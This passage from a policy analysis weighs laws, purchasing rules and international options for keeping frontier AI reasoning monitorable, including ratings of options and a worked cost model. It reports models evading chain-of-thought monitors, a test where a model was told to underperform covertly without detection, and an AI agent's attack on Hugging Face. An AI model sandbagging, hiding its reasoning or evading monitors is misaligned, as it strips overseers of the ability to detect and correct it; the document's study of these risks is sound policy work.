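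The AI Office and the signatories could make these changes without amending the Act, which makes the code the quickest route to a monitorability duty backed by penalties. However, the Act mainly concerns models that reach the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers a prototype used only inside an American laboratory. Some signatories might also withdraw if the code became much stricter.

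### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them under agreements with developers, so a company could refuse access or withhold its models' chains of thought without breaking any law. Requiring developers to keep their models monitorable would take a new act of Parliament. The simplest version of such an act would give the institute a legal right to the access it now negotiates.

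China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude research and internal systems that aren't offered to the public. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. The measures don't mention the chain of thought, but officials could use these powers to ask about latent reasoning in a public chatbot.

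### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can infer it, for example when a company can't obey both laws. A later federal law could therefore make a state monitorability rule unenforceable, even if the rule was lawful when it passed.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and called for legislation to preempt them. An executive order can't preempt state law on its own, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

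The FRONTIER Act would do much of that. Its Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California might argue that the duties it enacted in 2025 are not "new" and so would still apply.

Read literally, the section would bar a state from requiring a developer to disclose whether its model loops, but it might let the state forbid looping, because a flat ban involves no disclosure, audit or incident report. A state also couldn't require approval of a safety case before training, because the section specifically covers such approvals. A court might still strike down a state ban as an obstacle to the federal scheme, but a state that can't require disclosure might be tempted to try a cruder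 rule.

The June draft would have closed that route. Saxena explains that it would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. A state depth cap would clearly be such a law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

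Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's 19 November revisions would let more protective state laws stand. The federal law would set a minimum, and California could also require monitorability reports. For supporters of a monitorability rule, this may be the most important change to the bill, since the July version would remove the state laws without replacing them with a monitorability duty.

State purchasing rules are the safest from preemption. Section 9 expressly allows states to regulate the AI their own governments buy and use, so a state could refuse to buy opaque models whichever version passed.

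The table sets out what each vehicle could carry as of December 2026.

| Vehicle | Status | Disclosure | Verification | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Now, if a developer puts monitorability in its framework; otherwise by amendment | By amendment | By amendment |
| State purchasing rules | Available now | As a condition of sale | As a condition of sale | Only on what the state buys |
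| FRONTIER Act | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 | By regulation or amendment | Strong access for verifiers of the largest developers | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | On request from the commerce secretary | Government auditors | Power to block unsafe models |
| Coons–Britt disclosure bill | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 | By adding monitorability to its list | FTC enforcement | No |
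| American AI Security Act | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 | To the government only | Review before release | If Congress adds loss of oversight to the review |
| FTC's existing powers | In force | No new duty | Investigation of suspected false claims | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Architecture now; monitorability by revising the code | Commission evaluations and outside access to CoTs | For serious systemic risk |
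| UK | No frontier statute | Voluntary | Voluntary testing | New act needed |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | To officials, for public services | Security assessments of some public services | No rule on architecture |

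## How intrusive and how hard to pass each option is

A monitorability duty may be impossible to pass even if it fits into an existing bill. The options are easier to compare when each is rated on how much it demands of developers and how hard it is to enact.

How intrusive a rule is depends on how much it limits what a developer may build or sell, what compliance costs and how large the penalty is for a breach. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that makes $40 billion a year, so the fine alone would hardly deter it.

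Political difficulty depends on who must agree, who will oppose the measure and how long similar measures took to pass. A pledge needs only the company's agreement, while a state law usually needs approval from two legislative chambers and the governor. A federal law needs approval from the House, the president and, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority usually can't end debate.

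The ratings below run from 1 (lowest) to 5. They are judgements about rules that apply to near-frontier models and impose restrictions like those in the sample clauses.

| Option | Intensity | Reason | Difficulty in a state | Difficulty in Congress | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | 1 | The company picks the wording and can withdraw it | 1 | 1 | No vote needed; OpenAI released its tests nine months after researchers asked developers for some |
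| Disclosure | 2 | Every design stays legal, and leading developers already run many of the tests | 2 | 3 | Three states have similar laws, but Trump opposes new federal rules |
| Outside verification | 3 | Every design stays legal, but outsiders see records, staff and raw reasoning | 3 | 4 | California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53; a bipartisan federal bill includes verifiers |
| Purchasing condition | 2 | A company can give up the government's business | 2 | 3 | A government has wide freedom over what it buys, though its agencies may want the opaque model |
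| Liability presumption | 3 | Every design stays legal, but an opaque one could lose very expensive lawsuits | 4 | 5 | Developers and their investors would probably fight it hard |
| Safety case needing approval | 4 | A regulator could delay or stop an expensive training run | 4 | 5 | California and New York both gave up milder limits on release |
| Minimum score | 4 | A finished model could fail and never go on sale | 5 | 5 | Opponents could truthfully say that no test is reliable enough |
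| Depth cap | 3 now, more if latent reasoning becomes much cheaper | Known open models that reason in text would fit under a loose cap | 4 | 5 | No American law limits AI architecture, and the measure is hard to explain |
| Ban on looping and latent reasoning | 5 | Even light looping becomes illegal | 5 | 5 | OpenAI reportedly already sells a model that loops |

More intrusive options are mostly harder to pass, but the depth cap is an exception. A loose cap would burden developers very little today, less than requiring a safety case for every new design. It would be about as hard to pass, though, because legislators would have to defend a number that few voters or colleagues understand.

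### What happened to earlier AI bills

California offers the best test of these ratings because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, sponsored two AI safety bills there and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both. SB 1047, from 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

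The bill passed the legislature comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which kept the duty to publish a safety plan but dropped the shutdown requirement and the limit on release. A summer 2025 version still required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

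SB 53 still uses the 10²⁶ threshold, so Newsom's stated objection to regulating by size can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. A better explanation is that SB 53 is less intrusive. The experts' report had also given him political cover, and a year of progress had made the risks easier to believe in, so either could also have contributed to his decision.

New York's RAISE Act followed the same pattern. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the limit on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and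 created the state's new oversight office. Hochul's changes suggest that a governor may accept close supervision of AI companies more readily than a power to keep their products off the market.

Both cases support rating disclosure low and anything that could block a release high. They provide no evidence on the ratings for a depth cap or a ban, because no state has come close to passing either.

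In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Supporters had tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, and when that compromise failed, even Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that senators are reluctant to take power from the states without putting something in its place, but weak evidence that they would agree on a federal rule.

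Congress has a poor record on technology rules. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in 2024, and that Congress has done little to act on the recommendation since. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. The wiretap law CALEA took about two years from the FBI's first proposal to enactment, with law enforcement pushing for it. California's SB 53 took about nine months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

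### What the new Congress can do

President Trump is the main obstacle to a federal law. Senators John Thune (the Republican leader), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating the bill on a duty of care. But after Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, Reuters judged the bill unlikely to pass. His administration has preferred arrangements that companies can decline. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes Executive Order 14409, the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release, as voluntary.

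CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* reports that Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats. They will therefore need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so in a full Senate they would need 67 votes, including 11 Republicans.

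Chuck Schumer, who will lead the majority, has said that Democrats will act alone if Republicans won't cooperate, partly through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. Reconciliation wouldn't help much here because a duty to keep models readable has too little to do with the budget, although Congress could probably attach a condition to federal money, as supporters of the moratorium did with broadband grants. Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill.

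Trump may prefer to bargain. WPXI's *The Latest* reports that on the day of Schumer's election, Trump said he saw room for deals on health care and other subjects, but also mentioned his veto. A short disclosure clause could be added to a larger bill that he wanted for other reasons, or to the annual defence bill. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, but it is very unlikely to do the same for a bill about AI alone.

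Some senators already care about monitorability specifically. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a 9 September letter asking OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight. Blumenthal used the letter to promote his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them.

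Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, went further in a letter to OpenAI the next day. He cited Astra's lower monitorability and wrote that the company should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show they were monitorable enough. That is close to asking for a minimum score, one of the hardest options to pass. He also asked OpenAI to explain the risk standard it had used to approve the release. Disclosure demands like this are much easier to turn into law.

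By November Van Hollen was stressing other risks. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* reports that he wanted Congress to have a plan for bioweapons and cyberattacks from its first day, to make AI companies liable for harm, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains AI beyond human control. He lost the contest to lead Senate Democrats 38 to 12, but limits on AI had been part of his platform.

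Interest extends beyond Democrats to Josh Hawley, a Republican who is investigating the Hugging Face attack. At the most intrusive end of the range, Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. His bill is unlikely to pass, but it makes a disclosure bill look moderate.

### Companies and campaigners

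OpenAI now asks for binding rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). The rules the company wants include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, all of which could cover monitorability. Pachocki wants voluntary safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

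Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, is sceptical. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The two positions may be consistent if OpenAI wants one national rule instead of many state ones. Lawmakers could find out by asking the company to endorse specific bill text that includes a duty to report monitorability and leaves stricter state laws in force.

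Other technology leaders have resisted regulation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in 2024 that regulating theoretical harms in advance would stifle open-source AI, and his company refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. Neither was talking about readable reasoning. Huang mainly objects to having many different laws, so a single federal standard might satisfy him, but Zuckerberg's objection applies to a federal law as well.

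In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for enforceable standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories range from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. That range should help a general AI safety bill, but the letter doesn't mention the chain of thought or hidden reasoning, so a sponsor would have to ask the signatories to support a monitorability clause.

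In *Astra is hard to monitor*, written after OpenAI released Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi calls for rules if they are needed to stop a race to the bottom. He considers legislation the best solution but doubts that the American government can act soon enough, so he wants voluntary commitments in the meantime. He would accept a legal ban on a particular technique if it were otherwise too tempting, but warns that a ban would have all the problems of a full pause on a smaller scale.

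### The argument about China

The most common objection to American rules is that China won't follow them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in September that the US couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Galetti, a philosophy researcher at the University of Johannesburg, explains in Business Day how this argument would apply to model architecture. Looping promises better models from the same computing power, and China is doing more with fewer chips, so American officials may be tempted not to insist on readable reasoning.

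How much this matters depends on how much computing power looping saves. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If the same were true of frontier models, a company that couldn't use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival that could. No American government would accept that for long. But experiments on small models have produced conflicting results on whether looping saves any computation. A government considering a ban should first find out from developers what the actual savings are.

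Bessent's argument is weak against disclosure. A developer that reports its model's depth and monitorability can keep developing at full speed, and Chinese companies gain nothing if the public sees only broad ranges.

Another worry is that a monitorability law would make models easier to copy, but such a law needn't make anyone publish a model's reasoning. Kahn points out that hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to distil, which is when someone trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models.

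A clear law might even help American companies compete, because a business that depends on a model can plan around a published depth limit much more easily than around a sudden order. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Democratic senators argued that the administration's unpredictable decisions were giving customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They pointed to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. The letter describes 18 days of private negotiations between the company and the Commerce Department.

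Galetti answers that neither country gains from AI it can't control. This is true, but both governments can want to avoid disaster without knowing what the other is building. If latent reasoning turned out to be very cheap and hard to detect abroad, a domestic ban would become difficult to sustain without an international agreement.

### Small and open-weight developers

A reporting duty takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue pays 0.005% of it, and one with $50 million pays 4%. Smaller companies may also have no one who knows how to test monitorability.

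Legislators can deal with most of this by exempting models well below the frontier. A small company with a near-frontier model is a harder case, because the model's hidden reasoning could be as dangerous as that of any other developer's model. Exempting the company would leave a gap in the law. It would be better for the government to run the common tests for small developers at public expense.

The original developer of an open-weight model can't watch how people use it, so a law that required constant monitoring of every copy would in effect forbid its release. Depth disclosure and depth caps both work well for these models, because anyone can calculate a model's depth from its published design.

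Good drafting may not end the political opposition. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes critics who accused a bill on catastrophic risks of "killing open source". They didn't change their minds when told that the bill placed no restrictions on open models in practice and imposed expensive duties on the closed frontier laboratories. Sponsors should state the exemption for open models in the bill's first section and expect to repeat it.

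### Who would write the rules

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller competitors. They may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Monitorability rules are especially open to capture because most of the people who understand the subject work for a few developers. OpenAI wrote the largest set of monitorability tests. If a regulator adopted them unchanged, every other company would have to meet a standard designed around OpenAI's models.

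A ban on looping could protect incumbents in another way. Looped models need less memory, so looping may help a newcomer with little hardware more than a company that already owns huge data centres.

However, the main American laws and bills put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, which makes them an unlikely way to protect those developers. Some of those developers' backers are also working against regulation. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) claims that people behind OpenAI, Meta and Palantir are spending millions of dollars to remove AI safeguards, though Demand Progress itself campaigns for regulation.

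Having government set the standards, as the coalition demands, partly addresses the risk of capture, but officials will still need help from the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the coalition's letter, had already urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard because it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. The risk of capture is greatest for a minimum score, since a small change in the test could decide whether a product goes on sale. It is much smaller for disclosure, since a company that influences the test gains only a better-looking number.

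### Whether monitorability is an easier cause than AI safety

A monitorability rule has some advantages over a general safety law. Legislators don't need to agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, only that a company should be able to tell what its own product is doing. The evidence is also unusually easy to understand. Mowshowitz observes that ordinary people instinctively recognise a chain of thought as the model's notes, whereas methods that examine a model's internals look alien to them. A senator at a hearing could, for example, read aloud what an agent wrote before it attacked Hugging Face.

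Many people inside the companies want a common limit too. Korbak, while still at OpenAI, called for leading developers to commit to never training a frontier-scale model that nobody could monitor. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wants legislation to establish independent audits. He compared the dispute over Astra's architecture to the public arguing on social media about a company's finances without audited accounts.

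Experts disagree about whether readable reasoning is worth protecting. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers the chain of thought too fragile to build a safety strategy on and opposes making its legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that expecting something to break eventually is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Shavit's argument is the stronger one on disclosure, because reports would show when chain-of-thought monitoring was failing. Achiam's objection has more force against a permanent ban, and opponents of any bill would quote him.

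The subject also lacks obvious victims. Voters can picture a bioweapon or a child harmed by a chatbot more easily than the danger of a looped transformer, which harms nobody until something else goes wrong. A column in Mint points out that less readable reasoning could be a commercial advantage, so companies that support safety rules in general may resist this one.

A requirement to disclose monitorability is therefore probably easier to pass than a broad safety law, and a restriction on architecture is probably harder. Even a disclosure requirement would struggle as a separate bill, since few legislators would spend much effort on it. It has the best chance as a paragraph in a wider safety bill, where it can pass with the votes of legislators who are unfamiliar with technical issues such as recurrent depth.

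## When to move from pledges to law

Delaney and colleagues would choose between pledges, domestic law and international agreements by comparing the size of the monitorability tax with the benefit to society. If the tax is low, a voluntary agreement may be enough. If it is higher, a government has to make companies comply. If it is so high that a national law would cause domestic developers to lose business to foreign ones, several governments have to act together.

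The rule includes no figures, and nobody outside the leading developers knows how large the monitorability tax is. But a legislator can work out which conditions each step depends on, then watch for signs that those conditions have been met.

### A worked example

All the numbers in the following cost model are invented, and the model is not from Delaney and colleagues. In it, several identical AI companies in one country each decide whether to keep their models monitorable or switch to an opaque design. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year for each company, relative to a world in which every company has switched.

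| Symbol | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| b | What a company itself gains from being able to monitor its models | 3 |
| k₁ | What it gains by switching while its rivals comply | 1 |
| k₂ | What it loses by complying while its rivals switch | 2.5 |
| s | The benefit to the rest of society | 10 |
| f | What the country loses to foreign rivals if only its own companies comply | 2 |
| c | The cost of staying monitorable | Varies |

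A company that expects its rivals to switch will still comply if c + k₂ is less than b, which is true when the cost is below $0.5 billion. A company that expects its rivals to comply gives up k₁ by joining them, so it will comply if c + k₁ is less than b, which is true when the cost is below $2 billion.

A domestic law removes k₁ and k₂ from the calculation because all the companies have to comply. The country gains if c + f is less than b + s, which is true when c is below $11 billion. An international agreement also binds foreign rivals, which removes f and raises the limit on c to $13 billion.

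| Cost (c) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 + 2.5 = 2.8, less than 3 | Companies comply unprompted |
| 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, more than 3; but 1 + 1 = 2, less than 3 | A pledge with disclosure holds |
| 3 | 3 + 1 = 4, more than 3; but 3 + 2 = 5, less than 13 | The pledge fails and domestic law pays |
| 12 | 12 + 2 = 14, more than 13; but 12 is less than 13 | Only an international agreement pays |
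| 14 | 14 is more than 13 | Nothing pays |

Between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, the outcome depends on what companies believe about one another. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. If p is the chance that a company's rivals will comply (all of them or none), the company should comply when

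p > (c + k₂ − b) ÷ (k₂ − k₁)

It needs to think the chance is better than one in three if the cost is $1 billion, and about 87% if the cost is $1.8 billion. As the cost rises, disclosure therefore matters more, and a false rumour that a rival has switched can do more damage.

*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) analyses two ways to get everyone to cooperate in such a situation. Both assume that someone can enforce commitments and that a third party can measure what each participant has invested. AI companies' pledges don't meet the first condition and only partly meet the second. Companies could try to make their promises enforceable by contract, but the law may not let rivals agree on how they build their products. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests commitments that, for legal reasons, would technically not be an agreement.

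The cost of complying also affects whether companies should want a law. Between $2 billion and $3 billion, each company would be better off if they all complied than if they all switched, but each would still break a pledge, so each should welcome a law that binds its rivals. Above $3 billion, a company spends more on complying than it gets back, so it should oppose the law even if society would gain a great deal. A developer that praises readable reasoning but fights an even-handed rule may expect the cost to be high, or it may just dislike how the rule is drafted.

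### Where the example could mislead

The benefit to society is the largest number in the example and the least certain. If it were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, a domestic law would be worthwhile only up to a cost of $2 billion. Pledges fail at that same cost, so there would be no reason to pass a law.

The loss to foreign rivals would probably grow with the cost of complying. If the loss were always two thirds of that cost, domestic law would stop being worthwhile when compliance cost $7.8 billion. The range of compliance costs in which only an international agreement is worthwhile would then be more than $5 billion wide, instead of $2 billion.

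Real companies also differ in how much they gain from monitoring. At a cost of $1 billion, a company that gained only $1.5 billion from monitoring would break the pledge. The others would then start losing customers to it, and some might break the pledge too. But companies deal with one another year after year, and the fear of setting off a race might lead them to keep a pledge even at a cost where it fails in the example.

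The benefit companies get from monitoring, b, could also rise. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same small flaw in behaviour is more dangerous in a more capable model. If he is right, companies will keep their pledges at higher costs than they would now.

The example also treats monitorability as all or nothing, and assumes that a law works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce. Its cut-offs are no guide to real policy, but the order of the steps should stay the same under most changes to the numbers.

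### Signs that pledges are no longer enough

Since the real amounts are private, legislators have to rely on events they can observe. The more a step restricts developers, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Step | What should prompt it | GPT-6 Astra, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | A leading developer reports a substantial fall in monitorability | Met |
| Require outside verification | A developer withholds what a verifier needs to check its claims | Partly met |
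| Require a safety case or cap depth | A rival copies the less monitorable design, or a developer takes it much further | No public evidence |
| Tighten the cap or suspend a model | A serious incident gets past a monitor that was running | Not met |

A disclosed fall in monitorability is enough to justify a legal duty to report test results, whatever caused the fall. OpenAI disclosed such a fall for Astra while keeping its pledges. Legislators don't need a precise threshold for acting, because if the alarm proved false, they would only have made companies publish some test results.

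A company's refusal to allow verification is harder to judge because it may have good reasons to protect its designs. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed Astra's architecture. The UK AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI also doesn't let the public run Astra with its written reasoning turned off, so outsiders can't measure what it can do without that reasoning. Together, these gaps leave rivals unable to check how far OpenAI has gone, though none of them is an outright refusal.

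The trigger for moving from pledges to law should depend on verifiers' written requests and the developer's answers. It should also apply if a developer releases a model before an agreed verifier has had time to finish. The dismissal of OpenAI's safety researchers is a poor basis for the trigger because the two sides still disagree about the reasons.

Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn feared most that other companies would copy Astra. Copying would show that the savings are large enough to tempt more than one company, and it would make the remaining companies trust one another less. Compulsory disclosure has to come first, because without it outsiders would probably learn of the copying only through a leak, as they did with Astra.

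Weak evidence suggests that rivals can't copy looping quickly. In *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, Digisensus, a small Lithuanian firm, describes running some middle layers of two Qwen models two or three times for each token, without retraining. It tried 34 configurations of one model and dozens of the other. None improved accuracy on a broad knowledge test by more than chance could explain. If this holds more widely, a rival would have to train a model for looping, so the change would appear only in its next generation of models. That would give a regulator some months to respond.

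An incident counts as one that monitoring missed only if the monitor was running. The Hugging Face attack doesn't count, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring that activity. It is evidence for requiring companies to use monitors, but it doesn't show that monitors have stopped working.

This trigger is also flawed because nobody may notice an incident that monitors miss. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without letting a monitor find out, and concluded that if the model tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A legislature shouldn't wait for real-world proof of something so hard to see. If independent testers can repeatedly get a model past the developer's full production monitoring, including its monitoring of actions, that should also count as a trigger.

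Astra therefore justifies a disclosure law now and is a reasonable argument for including verification in it, but it doesn't justify a ban. A cap or a compulsory safety case would be premature if it took effect immediately, though a legislature could write one now that starts later.

### Acting early or waiting for better measures

The main reason to act early, according to Redwood Research, is that an opaque design is easiest to drop while it is still an experiment. Redwood's Alex Mallen expects that groups of agents would eventually communicate in internal states because it is more efficient, and that companies would then find it hugely expensive to return to models that think in words. Developers also can't simply tell a finished model to be more open. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable in a test involving cheating, monitors did no better.

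Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, worries that companies will begin with a small amount of latent reasoning and steadily add more, because they have no obvious place to stop. A legal limit would give them a stopping point, even if the limit were somewhat arbitrary.

The case for acting early depends on how much the law would cost if it turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose a loose depth cap would cost a developer $0.2 billion if it weren't needed, while rebuilding an opaque product line would cost $4 billion if the cap came too late. Acting now is worthwhile if the chance of needing the cap is above 5%. If the law were instead a ban that would cost $3 billion if unnecessary, the chance of needing it would have to be above 75%.

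Waiting would give researchers time to improve their measures and make legislators less likely to act in panic. When The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "very bad if true". After Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Larsen called this great news and judged the architecture less bad than he had assumed. A legislature that acted on the first report might have written a ban aimed at a much more radical architecture than the one OpenAI had built.

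A law could also make a later shift to opaque designs more abrupt. If it held companies back for five years and then collapsed, they could all apply five years' growth in computing power to these designs at once, and models might improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. Licensed prototypes and a gradual relaxation of the limit would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

These arguments favour introducing the duties at different times. A minimum monitorability score should wait for a reliable test. A depth cap can come sooner, since the measure Sheffield and colleagues propose already works before training begins. Disclosure can begin with existing tests and would help improve them.

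A legislature that waited for a trigger before it started drafting would probably be too late. Even California's relatively quick SB 53 took far longer to pass than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and Astra. The statute could instead require disclosure at once and include a depth cap that begins automatically:

> The depth limit takes effect 90 days after the regulator finds either that two or more developers have each released a near-frontier model at least twice as deep as their previous one, or that a near-frontier model caused serious harm after evading a working monitor. The regulator must publish its evidence, and a developer may challenge the finding in court.

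Companies would know the limit in advance and could plan for it. Each would also have a reason to discourage its rivals from building deeper models, since a second deep model would bring the limit into force for everyone. Two modest increases in depth could also trigger the limit, so it should be loose enough to allow ordinary models.

### The case against relying on readable reasoning

Joshua Achiam objects to organising safety policy around the chain of thought (CoT) at all. When Yo Shavit challenged him, he answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. He worries partly that people would keep feeling reassured by a technique he expects to stop working.

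There are good reasons to share Mowshowitz's pessimism. He thinks that if growing capability is the only cause of Astra's decline, CoT monitoring is unlikely to survive another year unless developers actively improve it. He also doubts OpenAI's suggestion that evasion may be limited to tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. A model could write down the innocent parts of a harmful plan and leave out the rest.

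Some of Achiam's colleagues expect something better to replace CoT monitoring. One, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internals would be at least as good as those that read its CoT. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that such methods will be strong and working by then. He thinks they could overtake CoT monitoring within a year, but only if the CoT loses nearly all its value.

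A temporary law requiring readable reasoning could still be worth passing, though Achiam is right that a permanent one would be a mistake. In the worked example, a domestic law at a cost of $3 billion makes society $8 billion a year better off per company. If CoT monitoring stopped working after three years, the law would still have been worth $24 billion per company. That sum would shrink if officials came to trust the CoT too much and neglected everything else, so the law should also fund research into replacements for CoT monitoring.

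Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He is worried about a gradual move towards a large number of loops, which a loose cap would address, but he isn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers.

Achiam also believes that publishing technical methods used in frontier models helps others catch up, and that only an extraordinary public interest should justify it. This is a good reason to publish only broad ranges of depth, but a weaker reason to keep the regulator uninformed, since telling an inspector that a model loops doesn't help a competitor build one.

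### Causes other than architecture

A law could preserve readable architectures and still fail to preserve monitorability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why monitorability is declining, none of them a change of architecture. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they leave alone. Models are also getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at doing without it.

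A law could limit the mixing of reasoning and messages by requiring developers to keep the two apart as far as possible and to let automated graders see only the messages. The other changes come with more capable models, and no design rule will prevent them. A law could still address their results, for example by requiring stronger safeguards once a model can plan serious sabotage without a written CoT.

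The evidence doesn't fully support Pachocki's account. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without a CoT, could do maths tasks that take people about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected tasks of only five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability, so he thinks something else must have changed. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the estimate. But Pachocki co-wrote OpenAI's November study, which found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT.

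How much this matters depends on how much of the future loss of monitorability comes from changes in architecture. In the worked example, if compliance costs $3 billion, the total cost including business lost to foreign rivals is $5 billion, while full monitorability is worth $13 billion. An architecture law would therefore have to preserve at least 38% of that value to be worthwhile. A loose cap costs much less, so it could be worthwhile even if it preserved a smaller share.

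Astra's decline is not a reliable guide to how much of what monitors miss is due to architecture. Architecture may well explain little of it in models within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but could explain nearly all of it in a design hundreds of times deeper. So even if Pachocki is right about Astra, a cap could still be useful.

If Pachocki is right about later models too, legislators should put more weight on results than on design, and he seems to want this. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

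### When domestic law stops being enough

A domestic law stops being enough when the cost of complying with it, plus the business lost to foreign rivals, exceeds the value of monitorability. In the worked example, where the lost business is $2 billion, this happens when compliance costs reach $11 billion. If the lost business were $8 billion, it would happen at $5 billion.

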